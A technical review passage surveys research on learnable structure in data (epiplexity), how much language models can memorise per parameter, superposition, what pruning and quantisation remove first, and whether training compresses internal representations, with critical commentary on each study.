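Cellular automata make good test data because their rules are known. The simplest ones are rows of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead from its starting state. An observer with unlimited computation could predict every row with certainty, but the researchers measured how much structure and noise there was for an observer with limited computation, using 100 million tokens of data per rule.

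| Data | Entropy for an unlimited observer | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| n coin tosses | n bits | about n bits | almost none |
| Pseudorandom output from a k-bit seed | at most k bits | almost n bits | almost none |
| Rule 15, given the start | none | low | low |
| Rule 30, given the start | none | the maximum | almost none |
| Rule 54, given the start | none | medium | high |

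Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the networks learned almost immediately. On rule 30, the loss did not fall at all. On rule 54, whose patterns include moving objects like those in the Game of Life, the loss kept falling slowly throughout training. The three programs are nearly identical in length and running time, so neither property indicates how much a learner can get out of their output.

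A second experiment tested the Game of Life argument on rule 54, with networks predicting 64 steps ahead. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. On small compute budgets the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Past a certain budget the step-by-step networks gave the shorter description, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks were learning more and more objects and collisions, while the step-by-step networks had found the short exact rule. That fits the curves, although the loss alone isn't enough to tell what a network computes. The step-by-step networks were trained to predict the intermediate rows, which gave them considerable help in finding the exact rule. The drop also shows how much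 an estimate depends on which networks the researchers try, since they would have missed the shorter description with only direct networks.

A learner may also need procedures that the program behind the data never used. A crime writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason backwards from the clues. To imitate this, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid up to five starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum. The computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h, as expected if the network were checking all 2^h possible starts. Epiplexity also rose with h, even though the program that made the data only applied the rule and deleted some cells.

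### Why the order of the data matters

The order of the data can matter a great deal to a learner with limited time, even though it doesn't affect Shannon entropy. If a text gives two large primes and then their product, the reader can predict the product by multiplying, but if the product comes first, the reader has to factorise it to predict the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind exists for certain functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, assuming such functions exist.

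They also trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on chess games written in two orders. One put the moves first and the final board position last, so the network could work out the position by following the moves. The other put the position first, so the network had to predict the moves that led to it. The board-first order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, although the difference vanished at small compute budgets.

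Finzi and colleagues then trained 10-million-parameter networks of both kinds on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The two did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at sorting positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much. They attribute this to a richer internal representation of the board. However, the sorting task presented a board position followed by an answer, which closely resembles the board-first training format, while the puzzles came as sequences of moves, which suited the moves-first network. The results could therefore be explained by familiarity with the format as well as by a richer representation.

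### Information that a given predictor can use

In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed another way to account for limited observers: restricting the predictor directly. They defined V-entropy as the lowest average log loss that any predictor in a chosen family V can reach. The usable information that X carries about Y is how much seeing X lowers that loss.

Suppose X consists of two fair bits and Y records whether they are equal. X contains one bit of information about Y, but a predictor that can only add up separate evidence from each bit does no better than guessing, because neither bit alone gives any information about Y. For this family of predictors, the usable information is zero. If an earlier step compares the bits and passes on the result, the usable information rises to one bit. Usable information is therefore a better guide to why a representation might be worth computing than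 ordinary mutual information, which processing can never increase.

Finzi and colleagues point out that V-entropy, like time-bounded entropy, measures only what remains unpredictable, not how much a learner had to acquire. They also object that it limits the time to use a predictor but not the time to find one. Their own definition, taken literally, has a similar gap because it allows any program that runs within the time limit, however hard that program is to find. Their estimates do account for training time, because the budget covers both training a network and using it.

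### Does more structure help on other tasks?

The practical hope is that a network trained on structure-rich data will build circuits, meaning parts that carry out identifiable computations, that it can reuse on tasks outside its training distribution. Text seems to transfer more broadly than images, and Finzi and colleagues offer epiplexity as an explanation. They start from published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more parameters and data. For a data set of M tokens, once computation is no longer the bottleneck, these give

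epiplexity = β / (1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1 − β)

where β measures how quickly loss falls with more data and D₀ is a fitted constant. With their constants, a trillion tokens of each kind of data work out as follows.

| Data | Epiplexity, billions of bits | Share of the total description |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 3.3% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels, read pixel by pixel | 5 | 0.15% |
| Images on a 32 × 32 grid of learned codes | 14 | 0.29% |
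| Video, in learned codes | 7 | 0.45% |

Text has by far the highest figure, but text tokens and image tokens are not equivalent units. Replacing pixels with learned codes nearly triples the figure for images. The figures are also far larger than anything that has been proved. The existence theorem shows only that some data have epiplexity growing at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. That logarithm is about 40 for a trillion bits, and the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. Some unknown fast program might model text with far fewer than 90 billion bits.

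*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) tests the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks, which it describes as largely untested. The researchers trained a separate 124-million-parameter network on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a common collection of training text. The epiplexity of each part correlated with its network's average accuracy on seven tasks that the networks had not been trained for (r = 0.88, p = 0.05). With only five data points, this result is suggestive at best. Two of the researchers also worked on the original paper.

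They then built EpiSelect, which keeps adjusting the mix of training text towards whatever it predicts will add the most epiplexity. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with ADO, an earlier method that favours text on which the loss is falling fastest.

| Network size | Ordinary sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

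These are average accuracies over ten tasks and three training runs. At the smaller size, the gap between EpiSelect and ADO is within the variation between runs. At the larger size, it is a real but small gain of half a percentage point.

Finzi and colleagues had earlier found that ADO, applied to the Pile, selected text with higher epiplexity and produced better networks than ordinary sampling. That success may be due more to web text than to structure. Su and colleagues showed that a network trained only on the Pile's general web text outperformed ADO, and that they could predict how well each selection method did from its use of that text. They therefore ran the EpiSelect comparison on a different, more balanced collection.

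Epiplexity also seems better at separating broad kinds of data than at ranking similar datasets. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for programs whose output makes good early training data for language models. Across different sources of such programs, higher epiplexity went with better prediction of Wikipedia text after further training (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, a measure of error). Epiplexity was less reliable within a single search. In two of three searches, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to better predictions.

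Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract from data, whatever the structure is about, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing for any particular task. A network could learn a great deal about chess openings and be no better at translation. In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) addresses this problem for market data, where an investor cares only about structure that improves a particular forecast. He counts how many bits a model saves on a stated target, such as future returns, after subtracting the length of the model. This measure is more relevant to the investor, but it requires choosing a task before valuing the data.

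## How much can a network of a given size hold, and what does it lose first?

Data can contain more learnable structure than a network can store. In theory, a network with too little space should lose the rarest regularities first. To test this on real networks, researchers have to measure how much a network can store, then see what it loses when space runs short or when they remove some of it.

### Bits per parameter

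Random strings make a convenient test because a network can learn nothing from them except the strings themselves. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. No string helps to predict another, so a network that encodes one in fewer than 704 bits must have stored something about that string. Adding up the bits saved on each string gives the number of bits memorised.

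Morris and colleagues trained Transformers, the design behind most language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The networks memorised small data sets completely. On larger ones, the amount they memorised levelled off at a ceiling that rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. This ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory and 3.83 when it took up 32. Morris and colleagues give 3.6 as a round figure. Doubling the precision raised the ceiling by only 9%, so most of the extra memory did not store more data. These values are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter settings that would store the most.

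Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can store. They trained networks on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. From how accurately each network recalled these facts, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Names aside, a biography contains about 48 bits, 16 of them for the birth date. Once each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, networks of many shapes and sizes held about 2 bits per parameter, or one person for every 24 parameters. After only 100 appearances, they held about 1 bit per parameter.

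Repetition may explain part of the difference between the two figures. In the random-string experiment, a network of 6.9 million parameters could hold about 36,000 strings, and with a data set of that size, each string would have come up some 57,000 times during training. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 appearances would add much. Another difference is the material. A network can store a random string verbatim, whereas the biographies came in many different wordings, and the network had to pick out the facts and use them to answer questions. Some of its parameters presumably went into handling English.

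Capacity estimates vary with the set-up. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) modified the random-string method to use random labels and found a much lower capacity.

| Study | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
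| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 times | 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | at least 2.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the first two studies into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The table suggests that even this range is too narrow to apply generally. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters in each study that varied it, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the material and the training.

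### Far more text than room

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the same ratio, a billion-parameter network would train on nearly 1.9 trillion tokens. The scaling laws that Finzi and colleagues used imply that text takes about 2.7 bits per token to encode, even with very good predictions. The training text therefore contains about 640 gigabytes of information, roughly 1,400 times what the network can hold.

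Most of this is noise, which a network can drop without getting worse at predicting new text. But Finzi and colleagues estimate that a single trillion tokens contain 90 billion bits of learnable structure, which is 25 times the network's capacity. The comparison is rough, because their estimate may be several times too high and a network's capacity for random strings may differ from its capacity for rules. Still, a network this small probably has to leave out structure as well as noise.

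When Morris and colleagues replaced the random strings with web text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they stored less about particular passages, and their loss on unseen text began to fall. The researchers suggest this may be because a full network can lower its loss further only by reusing what passages have in common. Training passages also became harder to identify. The researchers tried to pick out those of a 1.5-billion-parameter network by their unusually low loss. They scored 0.96 when the network had trained on 19 million passages and 0.55 when it had trained on 171 million, where guessing would score 0.5.

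Junk text in the training data most reduces a network's capacity to store rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk, using seven junk tokens for each useful one. For facts that appeared 100 times, capacity fell to a twentieth of what it had been without junk. With 1,000 appearances, it reached about three quarters of the level that junk-free training achieved with 100. Putting a marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might precede an encyclopaedia article, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, because the networks learned to favour the marked source without being told to.

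### Fitting many features into few dimensions

A layer of a network represents its input as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. If every feature of the input had its own direction at right angles to all the others, a layer could represent only as many features as it has dimensions. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), the layers of language models are at most a few thousand dimensions wide but have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as any more abstract concepts. They do this through superposition, which means encoding more features than a layer has dimensions, and as a result the features interfere with one another.

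In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a toy network for studying superposition, and Liu and colleagues adapted it. The network takes a long list of features, most of which are zero at any one time. It compresses the list into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it, setting any negative output to zero.

Suppose there are two features and only one dimension. The network can write the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. When only one feature is active, the network reconstructs both perfectly, because the inactive feature comes out negative and the network turns it into zero. When both are active, they partly cancel, and the reconstruction is wrong. Let each feature be active with probability p, independently of the other, and let its strength then be anywhere from 0 to 2 with equal probability. The average squared errors are

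dropping the second feature and reporting zero for it: (4/3) × p

sharing the dimension: (4/3) × p²

Superposition is useful when features are sparse. It makes the error a hundred times smaller for features that are active 1% of the time, but this advantage disappears for features that are always active.

With more features and more dimensions, an active feature leaks a little into the reconstruction of many others, by an amount that depends on the overlap between their directions. When features far outnumber the m dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the leak, so interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, the largest overlap can be as small as about 3%, which gives a squared leak of 0.1%. At most about 500,000 directions can keep their overlaps this small.

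Liu and colleagues compared toy networks with weak and strong superposition, which they controlled with a training setting. Under weak superposition, the network represents the most frequent features almost exactly and drops the rest, so the loss is proportional to how often the dropped features occur. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, doubling the width ideally lowers the loss by only 13%. Under strong superposition, doubling the width halves the loss for many frequency patterns, unless frequencies fall off very steeply. Sharing dimensions thus lets a network represent rare features imprecisely instead of dropping them, but attackers may be able to exploit the resulting interference between features.

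### A gap that more data cannot close

Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, gave the scaling law for language models this form in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the uncertainty in language itself, which remains however good the model is. B/D^b is the loss from limited data. A/N^a is the loss from limited model size, which would remain even with unlimited text and so limits the model's fidelity. Liu and colleagues use a value of about 0.35 for a, taken from a later analysis of the Chinchilla results. At that value, halving A/N^a takes about seven times as many parameters.

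Superposition may explain this term. Liu and colleagues examined four families of openly available language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' token directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, as in the toy network. After they separated out the part of the loss that does not depend on size, the rest fell in inverse proportion to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the power of 1 expected from interference. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as about the 2.5th power of width, so an exponent of 0.35 for parameters corresponds to about 0.88 for width.

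The agreement is good but does not rule out other explanations. Larger models have more layers as well as wider ones, so some of the improvement must come from better processing of the text, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that this part of the loss shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts a loss inversely proportional to width for a different reason, which is that a wider network averages the noise of many parameters with the same function. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

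Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, asked what the best possible learner would do if its model were too small for its data. In their setting, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer generates the data, and the learner is limited to a finite network and a fixed amount of computation. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the learner should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found in practice. If training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data, a learner with a hundred times the computation should use ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Jeon and Van Roy take the continuing gains from larger models as a sign that the processes behind real data are more complex than any model people have fitted to them.

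### Storing the same thing twice

A network can also waste space. The same facts may appear in English and Swahili, and a learner that minimised description length would store them once, along with a way of translating between the languages. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) tests whether networks do this in a deliberately hard case. The experiment copies a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens up to eight times, so that the same English text can appear in several versions with identical structure but no tokens in common. Token 500 in the first version, for example, means the same as token 16,884 in the second.

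The networks, which ranged from about a million to a billion parameters, mostly failed to find the common structure. A 42-million-parameter network took five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight versions as with one. The final loss also rose with the number of versions. To test whether the extra versions were using up capacity, Howe and Wingate replaced the second version with other material. Russian text held back the network's progress in English, but random tokens did not. The structure of the added data, rather than its quantity, seems to use up capacity.

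These losses are avoidable. When Howe and Wingate gave the copies of each token identical starting values, the network learned as fast as it did with a single version. When the starting values were random, even adding translations to the training data often didn't prevent the losses. A billion-parameter network with eight versions learned to translate between them almost perfectly when translated pairs made up 6% of its data, but its general predictions didn't improve until pairs made up half of the data, and with two versions, adding pairs never helped.

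Howe and Wingate trained a 35-million-parameter network on facts about 15,000 invented people. Trained only on biographies, it recalled 83.8% of the facts. When the same facts also appeared as questions and answers, recall from the biographies fell to 18.8%, though the network answered nearly all the questions correctly. Giving each format its own vocabulary raised biography recall to 51.5%.

Howe and Wingate interpret this as competition for capacity, but that is doubtful. If their profiles contain about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, all 15,000 together contain about 700,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the network could hold 70 million bits, a hundred times as much. The problem may therefore lie more in how the network learned than in how much it could store.

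It is also unclear how far the results carry over to ordinary models. Real languages share names, numbers and many word stems, which could help a network connect them. Howe and Wingate did find that networks of up to 620 million parameters, trained on English and Chinese together, were at first hardly better than networks with completely separate vocabularies, but the larger networks were trained too little for this result to be conclusive.

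### What goes first when a network shrinks

People often shrink networks after training so that they use fewer computing resources to run. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the original.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) gave an early warning, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, that average accuracy conceals the damage compression does. At each level of pruning, they trained 30 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also quantised unpruned networks. They then counted the classes whose accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the average.

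| Treatment | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16 bits per weight instead of 32 | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8 bits, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would show a significant change by chance. By that standard, storing weights in 16 bits did no clear harm, and pruning 30% of them did very little. Pruning 90% lowered average accuracy by only four percentage points, but a few classes lost a great deal, while others gained slightly relative to the average.

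The images that pruning affected most were often hard to classify even without pruning. At 90% pruning, the most common prediction changed for about a tenth of the test images. Unpruned networks got only 40% of these images right, compared with 77% of all images. People who examined a sample judged that 44% of them required a fine distinction, such as one between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other images. They also found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20%, compared with 9% of the others. So some of what pruning removed may have been memorised labelling mistakes, and losing those does little harm.

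Pruning also reduced robustness to perturbed inputs. On ordinary photographs, networks with 90% of their weights removed were about 5% less accurate, in relative terms, than unpruned ones. The gap grew to 8% when Hooker and colleagues changed the brightness of the photographs, and to 40% when they added the speckled noise typical of poor light.

Medical images show the effect of rarity more directly, because some diseases appear hundreds of times as often as others in the training data. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned two kinds of network trained on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin lesions. The most common X-ray label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With some exceptions, performance on rarer conditions deteriorated earlier and further under all four pruning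 methods. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that a network stores common diseases in several redundant ways and rare ones in only a few, so pruning is more likely to remove something essential to a rare one.

One of the methods, SNIP, keeps the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive. It did the least damage and sometimes improved recognition at low or moderate levels of pruning. Some of this advantage may come from extra training, however, because Khalid and colleagues trained the networks further after pruning with SNIP but not after simply removing the smallest weights.

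Neither Hooker and colleagues nor Khalid and colleagues tested distillation. A distilled network should have the same storage limit as any other network of its size. At 2 bits per parameter, a student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters can store at most a tenth as many facts as the teacher could. That may be enough if the teacher stored far fewer facts than it had room for.

Spare room may also explain why mild quantisation is often harmless. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each weight in 8 bits left the capacity of 2 bits per parameter intact, even in networks that were already full. With 4-bit weights, capacity dropped to 0.7 bits per parameter.

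Compressing a language model often degrades its performance in less common languages first. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested translation in 55 languages with five models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Quantization to 4 bits often preserved translation quality for large models and for languages with plenty of training text. Quality fell significantly for languages with little text, especially at 2 bits. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) reports that reducing models of under 4 billion parameters to 3 bits worsened perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

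The method of quantisation matters as well as the number of bits. Many methods use a sample of text, often in English, to decide which rounding errors to avoid. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared samples in different languages and found that a multilingual one gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model its lowest average perplexity over ten languages. The damage to other languages therefore depends partly on the choice of sample. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title for k-quantisation, a family of methods common in GGUF, a file format for language models. Marie and Fujita likewise found that GGUF variants were the most consistent of the four techniques they compared, even at 2 bits.

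Some of the damage can be repaired with few extra parameters and little training. Thomas added a small correction for each language to two quantised models of about 3 billion parameters. Each correction increased the number of parameters by 0.12% and took less than 20 minutes to train. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the corrections reversed 70–83% of the increase in perplexity caused by quantisation. On a multilingual test of knowledge, they recovered only 17–28% of the lost accuracy.

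## Does training compress a network's internal representations?

People who prune or quantise a network remove detail on purpose. Ordinary training might also remove detail, although the log loss doesn't require it. The loss falls when a layer holds more information about the right answer, but it doesn't rise when the layer also holds irrelevant facts about the input. Experiments are needed to show whether networks drop those facts anyway. This matters for robustness because dropping detail can help with noisy inputs but hurt when the task changes.

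### Two phases in a small network

In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed plotting each layer of a network on the information plane. This is a graph of I(Y;Z), the information the layer's activity Z carries about the correct output Y, against I(X;Z), the information it carries about the input X. They suggested that trained layers should approach the information bottleneck's curve of best trade-offs between the two. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) also credit them with predicting that a network would first fit its training data and then compress its representations.

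Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported both phases and presented them as a new finding. Their networks were tiny. Each learned a yes-or-no rule about strings of 12 bits, of which there are 4,096. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Fifty networks with different starting weights behaved similarly. For the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of epochs, they slowly lost information about the input.

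Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to noise in training. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Early on, the pushes mostly point the same way. Once the error is small, they largely cancel out, and the weights wander randomly among settings that fit the data about equally well. They argued that this wandering favours settings that retain less information about the input, and they believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks.

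Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's results suggest that the benefit of compression depends on having enough data. When the networks trained on 85% of the inputs, the layers mostly kept gaining information about the label during compression. When they trained on only 5%, compression removed much of that information, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed most of the overfitting to compression.

### Why the information is hard to measure

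In an ordinary network, the input completely determines the activity of every layer. If each of the 4,096 inputs produces even a slightly different pattern of activity, the pattern identifies the input and I(X;Z) is exactly 12 bits. It stays at 12 bits throughout training, however close the patterns get. For inputs that vary continuously, the information is usually infinite. The true value is therefore a poor measure of what a layer has learned.

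Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got a changing value by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recording only which bin each unit's output fell into, so their estimate depends on how the outputs spread over the bins. Suppose a single unit receives a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh. The outputs spread over 24 bins when the weight is 1, but 83% of them land in the two outermost bins when it is 10. This halves the estimated information, even though tanh is reversible and no information has been lost. ReLU, a more common function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With bins of the same width, the same increase in weight raises the estimate for a ReLU unit.

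| Weight | Estimated information, tanh unit | Estimated information, ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 10 | 2.3 bits | 4.6 bits |

Saxe and colleagues (2018) objected to the two-phase account. They traced the compression phase to tanh and reported that ReLU networks did not show it. The weights in the 2017 experiments did grow considerably during training, as this explanation requires. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) went further and questioned what such mutual information estimates measure. A falling estimate shows that the patterns for different inputs are crowding into the same bins. This isn't strictly a loss of information, but it could matter in practice because a little noise would make the crowded patterns hard to tell apart.

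Later experiments gave mixed results. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits, so tanh can't fully explain the compression. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used noisy layers, which keep the information finite, and found no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of phases seemed to vary between layers. The first switch to compression also came as the loss began to fall faster, whereas Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen it only once the error was already small.

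Researchers can also study how representations change without estimating mutual information. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) measured whether a network represents the difference between a square and a circle in the same way for red shapes as for blue ones. A score of 1 means the two differences point in exactly the same direction. In a network trained on pictures of simple objects, the score didn't rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. Their theory predicts that ReLU makes the score depend more on how the inputs are arranged and less on the targets. The activation function can therefore change the representations themselves as well as the estimates of their information.

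### Compression in language models

Conklin and colleagues brought the dispute to large language models. Sorting every unit's output into bins would take too much memory at that scale, so they used a method called soft entropy estimation. They scale each representation to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and scatter 100 reference directions at random. Each representation is then shared out among them, with larger shares going to nearer directions. Averaging the shares over a body of text gives a distribution, whose entropy is H(Z). Doing the same for only those places where the current token is x gives H(Z | X = x), and the information is

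I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | X = x)

Z contains a lot of information about whether the current token is "river" if the representations of that word point roughly the same way while the others spread out, and none if they spread as widely as the rest. Conklin and colleagues average the results over all layers and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

This method avoids part of the earlier problem. It ignores length, so the estimate can't fall just because all the activity in a layer grows by the same factor. Sharing each representation among several directions also acts like a fixed amount of noise, which keeps the estimate finite. The estimate still depends on how strong that noise is, and Conklin and colleagues don't claim to measure a model's true entropy. When they halved the number of reference directions, the values changed but the overall pattern did not.

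Conklin and colleagues used the current token or the last two, three or four tokens as the input X, and the same number of following tokens as the output Y. They measured how much information the models' representations held about each, using 10,000 samples of web text at many points in the training of OLMo2, a family of openly available language models. The representations in the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information about the following text, then lost information about the input as the loss began to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the bound they used for optimal compression. They suggest that a model may need a minimum size to compress data of a given complexity.

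Two other families make the role of size less simple. The figures below divide the number of training tokens by the number of parameters.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | about 43 | still gaining information |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | about 210 | compresses |
| OLMo2, 1 billion | about 4,000 | drifts away from the bound |
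| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | about 6,500 | compresses somewhat but does not approach the bound |

Compression may therefore depend on how much text a model is trained on relative to its size. Too little text may leave the model in the first phase, and too much may exceed its capacity. Four models from three families are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in their data and training methods.

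The width of the context also affected what the 7-billion-parameter model lost. For single tokens, it lost information about the input but kept information about the output. For three or four tokens, it lost both, so the second phase removed some predictive information along with the irrelevant detail. Conklin and colleagues think this is because the text before a given point and the text after it come from the same source, which makes it hard to compress one without the other.

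### Does better compression mean better performance?

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They divided each model's information about the output by its information about the input, and treated a ratio close to 1 as nearly optimal compression. They also measured how well a model's representations separated answers people preferred from ones they rejected.

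| Measure, using single tokens for the first three | Rank correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08, not significant |
| Output information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

Instruction following was an exception. The ratio did not predict it (r = 0.07), but information about preferences did (r = 0.39). This makes sense because models learn to follow precise instructions mostly after their main training on text.

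A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' ranks. Models from the same family share data and training methods, so the 47 models are fewer than 47 independent cases. Conklin and colleagues also calculated a correlation that adjusts for the number of parameters, but they did not make any model compress more or less to see whether its scores changed. Another factor, such as better training data, could therefore improve both the ratio and the scores.

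The bound is a simplification too. Conklin and colleagues use the line where I(Y;Z) equals I(X;Z), which no representation computed only from X can exceed. The true bottleneck curve generally lies below this line, as they acknowledge, so a model might be on the curve and still have a ratio well below 1. They could not calculate the curve for the large vocabularies of current models.

For single tokens, the line isn't a strict limit, because a model's representation of the current token also draws on everything before it. After "once upon a", the representation can hold much more information about the next word, "time", than the token "a" could supply. A high ratio may therefore partly reflect good use of context. Conklin and colleagues found that better models use less of their representations for single tokens and more for combinations of two to four. The models read up to 512 tokens at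 a time, but the researchers could not measure longer combinations because most of these are too rare in the sample.

Conklin writes in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay for general readers, that more compression brings "more robust generalization" as long as the information about the target is kept. The benchmark results don't test this. The benchmark questions differ from the web text used to measure compression, but nobody perturbed the questions or compared each model's accuracy before and after a change of distribution. A model with a high ratio could still lose accuracy under either kind of change.

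### Do language models compress concepts harder than people do?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people using classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort each model's internal vectors for the items into as many groups as there were human categories.

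The groups matched the human categories fairly well. In the best layer of each model, agreement averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were much worse at capturing typicality. For most of them, human typicality ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with the similarity of an item's vector to its category's vector.

Shani and colleagues also scored how efficiently the groups compressed the items:

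score = I(X;C) + average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group

Here X is the item, C is its group, and a lower score is better. The models' groups always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress aggressively and lose fine distinctions, whereas people keep seemingly inefficient categories because these support flexible reasoning.

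The comparison favours the models, however. If people and a model each divide the items into ten equal groups, the first term is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for both, so only the second term can differ. K-means works by reducing that term. The distances are also measured between the model's own vectors, which people never used to form their categories. The human categories would therefore probably have scored worse even if people's mental representations were just as compact.

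The differences between models also fit poorly with the idea that efficient compression loses meaning. Encoder models such as BERT, which read a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token, had better efficiency scores than the other language models. They also agreed better with human categories and, in most cases, with typicality ratings. Comparing layers within a single model gives better evidence for a trade-off. On one set of ratings, BERT's correlation with typicality was 0.38 at the input layer and −0.12 in the layer that separated the categories best.

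Shani and colleagues found no significant link between efficiency scores, where lower means better compression, and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20). But they tested only 13 models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39. That range includes a link between better compression and better performance as strong as the one Conklin and colleagues found, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

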